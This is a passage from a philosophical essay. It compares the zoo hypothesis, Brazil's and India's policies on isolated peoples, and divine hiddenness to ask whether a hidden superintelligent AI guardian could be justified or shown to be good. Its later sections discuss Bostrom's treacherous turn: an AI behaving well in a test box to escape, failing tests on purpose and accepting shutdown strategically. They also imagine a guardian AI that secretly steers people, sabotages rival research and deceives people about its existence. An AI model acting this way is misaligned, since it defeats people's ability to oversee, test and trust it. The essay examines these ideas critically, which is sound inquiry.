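In a 2004 revision of the essay, he noted that the aliens would have no reason to hide unless they cared. He doubted that most of them do. He suggested that humans may be to them roughly what oysters are to us, and guessed that a few of their scientists find us worth studying while the rest have never heard of us.

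### A law against contact, and a fake sky

Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis (1987) turns the non-interference in Ball's zoo hypothesis into something like a law. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes both hypotheses as a uniform policy among advanced civilizations of avoiding contact with newcomers to a "Galactic Club". In Fogg's version, the ban protects the club's members as well as the newcomers.

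The science fiction writer Stephen Baxter went further with his planetarium hypothesis, in which the sky is a fake that makes the universe look empty. This would take far more power than keeping quiet but less cooperation, because whoever ran the planetarium would control every signal that reached us, so no other civilization could give the secret away. It would also be a much larger deception, making nearly all our astronomy false, while Ball's keepers leave us ignorant of only one fact about the galaxy.

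### One civilization that breaks the rule

Without a fake sky, a single spacecraft or message would end the secrecy. If each civilization that could reach us has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the rule, and they decide independently, 100 civilizations have only a 37 per cent chance of all keeping it. For 500 civilizations, the chance is below 1 per cent. These estimates are generous because they treat each civilization as a single decision-maker. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) points out that the keepers would also have to control their own trespassers and prevent accidental disclosures.

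The calculation is much less damaging if the civilizations don't decide independently. In 2011 Thomas Hair argued that the first civilization in the galaxy could have set the rule for everyone else. He assumed that the dates at which civilizations arise follow a bell curve, which makes the first likely to arise well before the second. In his model, the first civilization could be alone for up to 300 million years. It could then guide each newcomer towards its standards, and the newcomers could pass them on.

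Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had left out distance. Forgan scattered between 100 and 10,000 imaginary civilizations at random around a ring of the galaxy, and gave each a random date at which it could first receive radio messages. For each civilization and the next one to arise, he calculated

*H* = *c*²*T*² − *D*²,

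where *T* is the time between their dates, *D* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one has worked out its own policy on contact. If two civilizations arise 20,000 years apart and are 50,000 light years from each other, *H* is negative, and the signal comes 30,000 years too late.

In Forgan's runs, *H* kept switching between positive and negative, so the "chain of culture" from one civilization to the next broke repeatedly. He then used a more realistic simulation that followed the formation of stars and planets. The chain broke in all 30 runs of a version with few civilizations, and a more crowded galaxy made the problem worse.

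A rule can also spread without a chain of neighbours. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) gave the civilizations limited lifetimes and put each one in a group with the earliest civilization it could have heard from. If they all ended up in one group, that group was a Galactic Club. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and arose within a few million years of each other, any number of them above a thousand tended to form about three groups. When they arose over hundreds of millions of years, almost every civilization was on its own unless there were more than 300. With 500 civilizations, a single club required an average lifetime of more than about 250,000 years, although the figure in the paper's abstract is several million.

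These models favor the zoo hypothesis in one way, since they assume that a civilization will share an older one's culture just by hearing from it. People on Earth hear from one another constantly, yet they agree on very little. Forgan concludes that if one rule holds across the galaxy, some group has probably imposed it, perhaps against the wishes of the others.

He also concludes, less convincingly, that one ancient, long-lived civilization would not unite the galaxy. He modelled this by letting lifetimes vary widely around a low average, which doesn't guarantee that the first civilization is the one that lasts. Light crosses the region in his model in about 65,000 years, so if the first civilization had a million-year head start and never died out, its signals would reach every later civilization in time. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) mentions a similar idea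 of Ronald Bracewell's, a "pre-emptive civilization" that enforces its rules on everyone who comes after.

Such a civilization could hide from us but probably not from its rivals. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) quotes the objection that anyone who closes part of the galaxy to others has to tell them it is closed. The rivals would then know about the zoo, and its keeper would have to stop them from telling us. The zoo therefore works best if only one civilization is close enough to reach us.

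### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) argue in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* that technological civilizations are extremely rare in our galaxy, absent from it, or hiding from us. They think other explanations of the silence are worse.

Crawford (2026) notes in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that, on very optimistic assumptions, one new technological civilization arises in the galaxy each year. Even if each lasted only a thousand years, about ten billion would have existed so far, and roughly one star in ten would have had one. None has ever taken over the Earth, or we would not be here. If civilizations have been common, Crawford thinks the best explanation is that they hide, but he sees no reason why so many would all choose to. He therefore leans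 towards the view that they have never been common.

The astronomer Amri Wandel has proposed that the extraterrestrials' agreement to stay hidden could be short, which would make it easier to keep. If they care only about technological societies, they need to have hidden for only a few thousand years, perhaps a few hundred. But his proposal doesn't explain why nobody seems to have settled on Earth in the billions of years before that.

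We would expect silence both from an empty galaxy and from a zoo, in which aliens watch us but stay hidden, so the silence doesn't favour either over the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an empty galaxy, a zoo and a galaxy full of talkative civilizations are equally likely, and that talkative civilizations would have had a 90 per cent chance of reaching us by now. When she learns that none has, her credence in the zoo should rise from 33 to 48 per cent, and so should her credence in the empty galaxy. The silence is strong evidence against talkative civilizations, but anyone who thinks a zoo more likely than an empty galaxy needs some other reason.

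Recent work suggests that the silence can be explained without extraterrestrials who choose to stay hidden. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes possible galaxies with eight parameters, such as how long intelligence takes to evolve and how long a civilization stays in space. It counts a combination as a solution if the chance of contact is at most 5 per cent. Solutions are spread throughout the range rather than clustered. Many of them involve life that takes over a billion years to emerge and become intelligent, and civilizations that don't last long. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) calls the celestial zoo one of the "rather extreme explanations" and argues that the most mundane physically possible explanation is the most likely.

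*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes a website inviting any extraterrestrials already watching us to get in touch, for example by email. A reply would be decisive, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) treats wilful concealment as completely untestable and a distraction from scientific searches.

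Crawford has a more promising idea, which is to search lunar soil for grains of strange alloys. A civilization that mines asteroids would produce huge amounts of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Even keepers who had quarantined the Earth might be unable to stop these specks from drifting in. Finding such grains would show that spacefaring civilizations have existed, though not that any of them is watching us.

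The zoo hypothesis also relies on guesses about motives. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) warns that we project human experience onto aliens when we expect them to conquer the galaxy as Europeans conquered much of the world. Expecting them to run a nature reserve does the same. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) complains that the hypothesis puts humans at centre stage, since otherwise the aliens would have nobody to hide from. That is a fair reason to doubt that such aliens exist, but if they did, they might still have a good reason to hide.

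### Is it right to leave a civilization alone?

In Ball's account, aliens stay away because people should make their own discoveries. The aliens, like Tegmark's protector god, may already have made all of those discoveries, so hiding can protect the effort of working things out but not the novelty of the results. They could also protect that effort without hiding, as a teacher does by withholding answers. Kuiper and Morris worried about *complete* contact, but aliens could announce that they exist without sharing anything else.

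Cultural diversity gives the keepers a better reason to hide. A civilization that develops alone may come up with art, institutions and mathematics that nobody else would have thought of. Merely knowing about an older civilization could reduce this variety. If people learned that the keepers had given up money or religion a million years ago, many would want to do the same, and the keepers couldn't prevent this by refusing to explain themselves. Ball came to think our culture was in little danger of being destroyed, because two cultures have to be fairly similar to exchange ideas at all. But people can imitate what they barely understand, so even a few rumours about the keepers might make our culture less distinctive.

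Diversity benefits a culture, or whoever enjoys studying it, but individuals may suffer for it. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years, and their deaths added nothing to human originality. If watchers could have stopped it with a single anonymous intervention, they let children die to keep a culture pure. It would be terrible for a doctor to leave a sick child untreated for the good of the group, though a biologist may do that with a sick antelope.

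The keepers can't ask whether we agree to be isolated, because asking would end the isolation. Governments face a similar problem with isolated peoples today. The keepers have some reason to wait, since telling people about the wider galaxy can't be undone, but the longer they wait, the more people die without having had any say.

Non-interference is therefore easiest to defend if it is temporary. The astronomer and novelist David Brin has considered keepers who wait until a species is mature enough to join them. Like Hick's God, they would one day show themselves. Non-interference is also easier to defend if the keepers doubt their own judgement. A civilization whose help has often made things worse has a good reason to be cautious, even when people are dying.

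### An absent guardian or a steering one

A guardian that stays away so that people can develop independently must not secretly guide them. Tegmark's protector god secretly guides people by slipping them ideas while they sleep, which makes it one of Ball's dabblers. The zoo hypothesis's reason for hiding counts against this god, because the more successfully it steers people, the less of their development is their own. Secrecy makes this worse because people can resist an influence only if they know about it.

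Ball also objected that dabbling would make the results of our experiments suspect. For example, suppose that in a vaccine trial with two equal groups, 100 unvaccinated people and 20 vaccinated people would have fallen ill, so the vaccine prevents 80 per cent of cases. If a guardian secretly protects 60 of those 100 unvaccinated people, the researchers see 40 cases against 20 and conclude that the vaccine prevents only half. They might then abandon it, which would harm everyone who could have had the vaccine later.

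Some kinds of protection are compatible with the zoo hypothesis. A park ranger can keep poachers out without changing how the animals live, and an AI could likewise deflect asteroids without changing how people live. But most of the disasters people might want a guardian to prevent, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, begin inside human society, so the guardian would have to interfere with what people do.

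A defender can reply that an extinct culture doesn't develop at all, so a guardian that steps in only to prevent extinction serves independence better than one that never acts. This seems right, but then the zoo's reason supports only a guardian that might act once in a century and otherwise lets people handle wars and epidemics themselves, not one that helps every day.

### An AI that grew up among us

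Ball's keepers come from somewhere else, and human history would have gone much the same way without them. An AI cannot be an outsider in that sense, because its development will already have changed human culture before it can choose not to interfere. People will have built it, probably from their own writing, and they may have relied on its less capable predecessors for years to diagnose illnesses and write software.

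If the AI then withdrew, it would change the culture again. Hospitals, for example, would suddenly need specialists they had stopped training. People could adapt if the AI gave them notice, but a guardian that wanted to hide its existence would also have to make them forget it, as Tegmark's Prometheus does. Erasing a whole society's memories would be one of the largest interferences in that society's history, which conflicts with a policy of non-interference.

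A secret project might avoid some of this by building a superintelligence that no outsider had heard of. But the AI would then have to disappear from its makers' view or keep them quiet, so it would be interfering in human affairs almost from the start.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that an extraterrestrial AI might leave us alone because an AI that humans developed independently could use algorithms very different from its own. An AI built on Earth might similarly value human ideas it had not influenced. But it would then be keeping people ignorant partly because they were useful to it, and they could reasonably ask to be told.

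### More than one superintelligence

If several companies or governments build superintelligences, none can stay secret unless they all stay hidden. One that wanted customers, or thought people had a right to know, could reveal the others.

AIs on Earth could agree more easily than Forgan's civilizations. Light takes less than a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, so each AI could hear from the others before forming its policy. AIs with similar training might also want similar things. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* proposes that AIs across the galaxy may have merged into one network, which would contain no rogue members. On Earth, a merger would solve the defector problem by creating Bostrom's singleton, but it would also leave no other AIs that might warn people if the guardian went wrong.

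Even a merged guardian could be exposed if people built another superintelligence. It would have to win over each new one or prevent people from building any, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper does. If it secretly sabotaged research to avoid exposure, it would no longer be leaving people alone. A guardian on Earth would probably have to keep interfering to stay hidden, whereas Ball's keepers could hide by staying at home.

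### The four questions

In this case, hiding is meant to protect a civilization's independent development, including the variety of ideas that comes from it.

Hiding protects this independence if the keepers leave people alone and nobody else makes contact. It protects the effort of discovery and some of the variety, but people's discoveries still aren't new if the keepers made them first. A guardian that steers people damages their independence, however well it hides.

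If extraterrestrials announced themselves but withheld their knowledge, people could still make most of the effort to learn things for themselves. But there would probably be less variety in how people live and think, because they would try to imitate the extraterrestrials.

This reason holds only if the guardian comes from outside the culture it protects, stays out of nearly all of that culture's affairs, and has no rivals who might reveal it. An AI that people built would fail the first condition, and it could meet the other two only if it did very little protecting and nobody built a second one.

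## Isolated peoples whom governments leave alone

Brazil and India keep their distance from much weaker societies, as Ball's zookeepers are supposed to do. We can't ask the zookeepers for their reasons, but Brazilian and Indian officials have explained theirs in public, and there are records of what happened when governments did make contact.

Isolated peoples avoid outsiders and have no lasting relationship with them. Survival International, a British group that campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, has identified 196 such groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Counts vary with the standard of evidence. Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015) reports that Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, had confirmed only 26 groups by then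 and had signs of up to 78 more.

### Brazil stops seeking contact

Until the late 1980s, Funai sent out "attraction fronts", teams that made contact with isolated peoples so that the government could build roads and dams on their land. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups* reports that only 87 of 400 Panará survived after outsiders contacted them in 1973 to make way for a highway. It also reports that the Waimiri Atroari, whose land lay in the path of another highway, fell from about 3,000 people to 500.

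Sydney Possuelo took part in Funai's contacts with isolated peoples and later came to oppose such contact. In Mongabay's *Q&A with Sydney Possuelo* (2023), he says the policy changed after an expedition to the Arara. Funai had been trying to approach them for nine years when, in December 1979, arrows seriously injured some of its workers. Possuelo first proposed removing the outsiders who had moved in with the new Trans-Amazonian Highway.

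In June 1987 he brought Funai's contact specialists together, and they agreed that the agency should contact a group only if it faced extinction. Funai then replaced its attraction fronts with "protection fronts", which guard the land around isolated groups and try to keep out loggers, miners and settlers.

Funai also watches the groups without meeting them. Its field teams avoid places that people are probably using and look for abandoned camps, where they record huts, tools and scraps of food. Other staff study photographs from planes and satellites. One team found a child's reed toy in a hideout of the Kawahiva, who were fleeing loggers and farmers. The toy was good news because groups in flight often seem to stop having children.

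The government has not fully carried out the policy. In 2014 it approved a fifth of the money Funai had requested for this work. The agency said it needed 30 frontier posts and 14 specialized field teams, but it had 15 posts and, by 2015, two teams.

### India's "eyes on, hands off"

The Sentinelese, perhaps 50 to 150 people, live on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. India made the island a tribal reserve in 1956. Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India* reports that India now follows an "eyes on, hands off" policy, with patrols and an exclusion zone that extends five kilometres out to sea.

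India has not always left the islanders alone. The anthropologist Anstice Justin went on official visits to the island between 1986 and 2004, and on the first he carried a sack of coconuts ashore as a sign of goodwill. *Why Revealing Uncontacted Tribes May Help Save Them* (Wallace, 2018) dates the last formal attempt at contact to 1988. The islanders killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018.

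In April 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed to make a video and left a coconut and a can of fizzy drink on the beach. Boursorama's *Inde* (2026) reports that he spent 25 days in jail, paid a 15,000-rupee fine and was then expelled from India. Police intercepted two fishermen near the island in February 2026. Justin now thinks India should resume organized contact, because it can't keep the Sentinelese isolated while people compete to be the first to land there.

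### How many people die after contact

The best figures on deaths from contact-related epidemics come from the Amazon. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects records of 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. The median epidemic struck a group of 180 people and killed 32 of them, or 18 per cent, within a year. The average death rate was 25 per cent, and the highest was 97 per cent.

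Epidemics have become less deadly over time. The paper's statistical model gives a death rate of 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one in 2015, which would still kill 18 people in a group of 180. The prediction is uncertain because the records include only four epidemics after 2000, and two of those were outbreaks of a type of hepatitis that kills few people. The sample may also make contact look deadlier than it is, because it would exclude any contact after which nobody fell ill. But it also leaves out several poorly documented missionary contacts that killed many people.

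Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, was present within weeks of several first contacts. He reports that deaths can fall almost to zero if a medical team stays on site, treats people around the clock and feeds them. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists looked after a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay, and only one person died. Nobody died in another Ache group of 35. But the team has to stay for years. Missionaries cared well for the Yora of Peru for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens died within a few weeks.

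Brazil was slow to provide such care in 2014, when seven young men of a people Funai calls the Xinane came out of the forest near the Peruvian border. They later said outsiders had attacked them. Some were coughing by the next day, but the first doctor arrived about a week later. Everyone recovered, and 34 Xinane came back for vaccinations. The doctor noted that the virus happened to be mild, and influenza might have killed many of them.

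### Should governments make contact first?

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June 2015 editorial in *Science*, Walker and Hill argued that governments fail in their duty if they "refuse authorized, well-planned contacts". They thought isolated groups had little chance of surviving unless governments protected them far better. They expected loggers or drug smugglers to reach many of these groups eventually, without doctors, so they saw the realistic choice as one between planned and accidental contact.

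This argument depends on how deadly planned contact is and how likely accidental contact is. As a rough calculation, suppose planned contact kills 2 per cent of a group, about the rate in Hill's two Ache cases, and accidental contact kills 25 per cent. Planned contact then saves lives on average if the chance of accidental contact is above 8 per cent. If planned contact kills 10 per cent, as the model predicts for 2015, that chance has to be above 40 per cent. If the team leaves early, as the missionaries left the Yora, planned contact may be no safer than accidental contact. An agency that gets a fifth of the money it asks for can't promise to keep deaths to 2 per cent.

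The critics doubted that any contact would go as planned. Survival International's *Defending tribes' right to remain uncontacted* (2015) cites Possuelo, who had once led a well-equipped contact, after which people still died. In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to the same journal, Feather (2015) argued that oil companies, loggers and governments would use "controlled contact" to gain access to the land. He pointed out that Peru had set aside land for the Yora but had already opened about a third of it to gas extraction.

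Common Dreams' *Amazon tribes resist US anthropologists attempt forcibly contact uncontacted* (2016) reports that the Guajajara, an Indigenous people who live near isolated Awá people in north-eastern Brazil and help to protect them, also rejected the proposal. Other Amazonian critics warned that it could lead to another genocide.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Ethnoground's *The decade of contact* (2017) calls the choice between forced contact and leaving people alone a false dichotomy. Feather wanted emergency doctors ready in case a group came out, and Walker and Hill wanted isolated groups to have better protection. They mainly disagreed about who may start contact. Feather thought the groups themselves should decide. My calculation of deaths can't settle that question, just as a surgeon's good results don't entitle him to operate on someone who refuses.

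However, a group's refusal of contact differs from a single patient's refusal of treatment, because the group includes children who have not refused anything. These children are among the most likely to die if loggers bring measles.

### What the groups know and refuse

Isolated peoples can refuse contact with outsiders they know about. *Flechas envenenadas, caçadores de cabeça e macaco no café* (Estrela, 2026) quotes Fiona Watson of Survival International, who says they may cross arrows on a path or shoot at helicopters. Many groups have also studied their neighbours closely before approaching them, sometimes learning people's names. The Xinane had probably known for years who ran the nearest Funai base.

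Their knowledge is still limited. Someone who has met only armed loggers may refuse contact because they expect murder and theft, and may never have heard of vaccines. According to Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone*, Walker and Hill believed that groups would choose contact if they had full information and realized that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. That may be true of some groups, but officials would have to get close enough to explain this, and the visit could start an epidemic before the group had decided whether it wanted contact.

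Isolated peoples can also change their minds, though it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they have. On 16 November 2026, about 20 Awá approached a Guajajara village in the Arariboia territory and asked for yams, then went back into the forest. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that it was the first such approach there in decades and that some of the children and older people looked very thin. Nobody outside the group knows why they came. If intruders had driven away the animals they hunt, hunger may have forced the visit, and it would be wrong to treat it as a free decision to end their isolation.

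Funai activated an emergency plan and said it was still not seeking contact. Some of the Awá were still meeting their Guajajara neighbours on 20 November, according to MetroToday's *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (2026). Local Indigenous leaders complained that the state had sent too many police and officials and that they might frighten the Awá away.

### What officials hide

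Funai keeps its distance but doesn't hide its presence. Its teams leave everything in an abandoned camp as they found it, partly to win the trust of the people who come back. One official explained that these people "will know that someone was there" and that the visitors meant no harm. People can also hear and see the planes that fly over their villages.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World’s Last Isolated Communities From Above* describes how Robert Walker counts isolated peoples' huts and measures their gardens in satellite images. These peoples presumably don't know that anyone can do this, or that the law forbids loggers to enter their forest. So Brazil conceals some of its watching and leaves much of its protection unexplained, but it doesn't hide the existence of the society that protects them. Anyone who wants help can walk to a village or a Funai base and ask.

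### An AI that people could turn away

Disease is the most urgent reason to stay away from isolated peoples, but it doesn't apply to an AI, which can send messages without infecting anyone. An AI could explain what it is and what it can do, then let people decide how much contact they want with it, a choice officials can't safely give the Sentinelese.

An AI guardian might have a reason closer to the second one, protecting land. Governments keep a boundary around isolated peoples because outsiders want what is inside it. If companies used powerful AI systems to manipulate people, a guardian could keep those systems out of people's lives. But a boundary works better when everyone knows where it is. India can punish a trespasser because it has told people how close they may go, and the public can notice if India breaks its own rule.

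Respect for refusal is the best reason in this case for keeping a distance, but it counts against secrecy, because people can't refuse a guardian they have never heard of. A defender might reply that the guardian could infer from what people write that most of them would refuse it, and stay hidden for that reason. If it then left them entirely alone, it would give them roughly what they wanted. But a concealed guardian goes on protecting or steering them, which is what they would have refused.

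Isolated peoples never agreed to Funai's patrols either, as the defender could point out. But the patrols mainly restrict loggers and miners, and Funai doesn't choose a group's leaders or settle its quarrels. A guardian that secretly stopped wars would restrict the people it protected.

Protectors who try to manage people's lives can harm them even when they mean well. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, who spent decades working with tribal communities in India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, says that misguided welfare policies have made these communities less self-sufficient. An AI that gave people too much help could also make them less self-sufficient, whether or not it hid.

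Funai also has to answer to other people. Antenor Vaz, who once worked there, used public documents to show how little money it was getting, and its officials had to discuss its failings at a public hearing. The isolated groups can't do this for themselves, but Indigenous organizations and campaigners can do it on their behalf. If an AI hid from all of humanity, nobody would be left to play that part. (What such a guardian would owe people is a larger question.)

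People might also need something from the guardian that it had not foreseen. The Awá could come out of the forest and ask for yams because they knew somebody was there, but people who did not know that an AI was guarding them could not ask it for help.

### The four questions

Governments keep their distance to protect isolated peoples' lives and land, and their freedom to decide whether to deal with outsiders.

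A government protects isolated peoples from disease by staying away, provided that it also keeps out loggers and other intruders. Concealing its existence adds very little protection, since many of these groups already know that outsiders exist.

Brazil and India protect these goods more or less openly, and when they fail, it is mainly because they have too little money and face too many intruders. An AI could be even more open, because it could talk to people without infecting them.

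The reasons for leaving isolated peoples alone apply to a protector whose presence is itself dangerous, or whom people know about and have refused. People can't have refused a concealed guardian, because they don't know it exists. Its presence could be dangerous in the relevant way only if merely knowing about it seriously harmed people, and even then it would have a reason to leave them alone, not to steer them in secret.

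## Whether people could know that a hidden AI is good

Every reason for hiding discussed so far assumes that the protector means well. Theists can take this for granted about God, but nobody can about an AI, and an AI's intentions are very hard to check if it hides.

### Goodness by definition and goodness as a fact

Schellenberg and most of his critics agree that God, if he exists, is perfectly loving. McBrayer and Swenson (2012), in *Scepticism about the argument from divine hiddenness*, call this a conceptual truth for traditional theists, who understand God as a perfect being. The dispute is therefore about whether a loving God would hide. If he wouldn't, God's apparent absence means that he doesn't exist, not that he hides because he wishes us harm.

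Whether a hidden AI is good depends on how people built and trained it. Its makers may have wanted a kind machine and got one that only seemed kind. Defining "guardian" as something that protects people doesn't show that a hidden AI is good, because we would still have to ask whether the machine is a guardian.

A superintelligence might understand ethics perfectly without being good, since it could use that understanding only to predict what people will do. Swinburne has suggested that a being who knows everything may also have to be perfectly good. John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, has some sympathy with a similar view, that if there are objective moral truths, more intelligent beings are more likely to discover them and act on them. But people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and Bostrom thinks that almost any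 level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

The philosopher Stephen Law asks why it is more reasonable to believe in a good god than in one who is equally powerful but wholly evil. According to Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, a believer in the evil god can copy all the theist's replies. For example, if a theist says God allows cruelty so that people can freely choose kindness, the other believer can say that the evil god allows kindness so that people can freely choose cruelty. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) argues against the obvious objection that an evil god would not have allowed so much good. So even if theists define God as good, they still need some reason to think that whoever made the world fits that definition. Someone who trusts a hidden AI needs a similar reason, and would normally look for it in what the AI does.

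### Reasons beyond our understanding

A defender of the AI might say that it has good reasons for hiding that people can't grasp. Sceptical theists say this about God, and they hold that our failure to see God's reasons is poor evidence that there are none. Their opponents often point to a particular case of suffering, such as a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. We can't see what good this does, so they conclude that it probably does none and that a good God would not have allowed it.

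The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates the reply with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and says it is free of germs. He isn't justified in saying so, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Sceptical theists think that God's reasons could be as invisible to us as the germs are to the doctor. Michael Bergmann, one of the view's main defenders, adds that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are. Even if we know what God wants, we may not see how an event helps to bring it about, just as a beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but can't see the point of many of her moves.

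McBrayer and Swenson apply this to hiddenness. Like Schellenberg, they reject both the coercion argument and the idea that God hides so that people can grow, but they conclude that nobody can tell whether a loving God would leave willing people without belief. They also accuse Schellenberg of relying on unknown reasons himself, because he thinks God would give everyone at least a weak belief in him but might have reasons not to strengthen it for a time. The accusation is less damaging than it looks, since Schellenberg thinks a person can begin a relationship with God with a weak belief but not with none.

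The standard objection to sceptical theism is that it undermines ordinary moral judgement. Danaher imagines someone who finds a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding to death. She should obviously free the child and call an ambulance. But a sceptical theist in her position has to admit that the child's suffering might be necessary for some good that she can't see, and that helping might prevent that good.

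McBrayer and Swenson reply that the woman in the woods still has a reason to help the child, because she might be preventing an evil that nothing justifies. They compare her to someone who sees a dog wandering and rings the number on its collar without knowing whether it is lost. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, thinks this reasoning permits her to help but doesn't oblige her to. He imagines a tribesman who finds a strangely dressed person about to cut open his wife, and has heard that such people sometimes save lives this way. The tribesman is permitted to attack the surgeon, but he does nothing wrong if he holds back. The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptical theist, because the tribesman has heard of surgeons, whereas the woman has never heard of a good that requires leaving a child to bleed.

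Maitzen points out in passing that if we understand too little about value to doubt God's goodness when people suffer, we also understand too little to infer it from sudden cures and averted disasters. Theists can accept this if they have other grounds for thinking that God is good. The point matters more for a hidden AI, because its defender has hardly any other grounds. If she says that its reasons for letting people die are beyond us, she can't treat its rescues as proof that it is kind.

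The AI could come out of hiding and tell people that it means well, but it might be lying. Erik Wielenberg has raised a similar problem about God, arguing that sceptical theists can't rule out that God has good reasons to lie. McBrayer and Swenson accept this possibility but reply that we reasonably believe other people, who might also be lying. In the same article, however, they say that our experience of human nature lets us predict how people behave but tells us little about God. By that standard, our trust in other people is a poor guide to whether we should trust God or a superintelligence. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg now blames the problem on the amount of unexplained evil in the world and a record of deception that he attributes to the Christian God, rather than on sceptical theism. An AI that came out of hiding would also have a record of deception, since it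 would have spent years misleading people about its existence.

### Danaher's dilemma

Danaher compares sceptical theism with what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Critics of Bostrom have proposed testing an AI in a "box", a closed environment that imitates the real world, and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI would behave well in the box to get out. It could also fail difficult tests on purpose so that nobody would worry about its abilities. It might let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

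A sceptical theist says we can't conclude that an evil is pointless because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly says we can't conclude that an AI is friendly because it seems friendly. In both cases, the reason is that we are dealing with a mind that can plan much further ahead than we can. Danaher then argues that Bostrom's reply leads to one of two conclusions:

- **The idea of the treacherous turn is absurd.** It would require us to suspect every AI, however well it had behaved, including IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. Danaher compares this with David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. We can't refute Hume, but we rightly ignore him when making plans. On this view, Bostrom should drop or revise the idea, and we can have more confidence in careful testing.
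- **The danger is even greater than Bostrom thinks.** If we have no idea how a superintelligence would reason, we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already deceiving us. Any benefits we got from an AI would not reassure us, because they might be part of a longer plan.

Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he gives a reason to favour the second. If God made everything, everything we observe is some evidence about him, whereas an AI's behaviour in a box is a small and artificial sample. In a summary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, he concedes that he overstated his case about systems like Watson, because their makers knew a lot about how they worked.

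The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the first argument. An unfriendly AI would have a motive to pass its tests, whereas nothing is trying to mislead us when the sun rises. We can distrust evidence that a deceiver would want us to see without giving up on learning from experience. An auditor who suspects a manager of fraud won't rely on accounts the manager wrote, but will still rely on bank statements. The second conclusion doesn't follow either, because some evidence about an AI might likewise be hard for it to fake. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely an unfriendly AI would be to produce the same evidence as a friendly one.

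### What fifty good years would show

Near-disasters that end well may lead people to suspect that they have a guardian, but not what kind. Suppose a woman is already sure that there is a hidden AI and wonders whether it is benign or malign. ("Malign" here includes an AI that hates nobody but would sacrifice people for some other goal.) Bayes' rule tells her how to change her mind when she gets some evidence *E*:

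odds of benign to malign after *E* = odds before *E* × *P*(*E* if benign) / *P*(*E* if malign).

A patient malign AI would protect people for as long as it needed them, so during that time an observer should expect a good year just as strongly as she would under a benign AI. Each good year therefore leaves her odds between the two unchanged. If she started out thinking that they were equally likely, she should still think so after fifty good years.

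Not every malign AI would be patient. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 50 per cent that the AI is benign, 25 per cent that it is malign and patient, and 25 per cent that it is malign and has a 10 per cent chance each year of turning on people. If the AI then behaves well for fifty years, she can almost rule out the impatient kind, which had only about a half per cent chance of doing so. Her credence that the AI is benign rises to about 67 per cent. More years of good behaviour would barely raise it, because they leave the odds between a benign AI and a patient malign one at two to one.

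A defender could object that a bad AI strong enough to do what it liked would have no reason to wait. If the AI has had that power for fifty years and people are still alive and well, this is real evidence in its favour. But the defender would need to know when the AI became so powerful, which is hard to find out if it is hiding. It might still be waiting because it needs people to run the power stations. It might also have no wish to kill anyone, and fifty peaceful years could be part of a plan to steer people slowly towards a way of life they would have hated had they seen it coming.

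Disasters may not be much evidence against a hidden AI's goodness. Even a benign AI has to let some happen to stay hidden, so its defender can say of any war or famine that preventing it would have given the AI away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some sceptical theists reason similarly about God. They argue that if we already assume God's reasons are usually beyond us, one more unexplained evil is no further evidence against him. If the AI's defender reasons in the same way, hardly anything short of catastrophe could count against her view that the AI is good.

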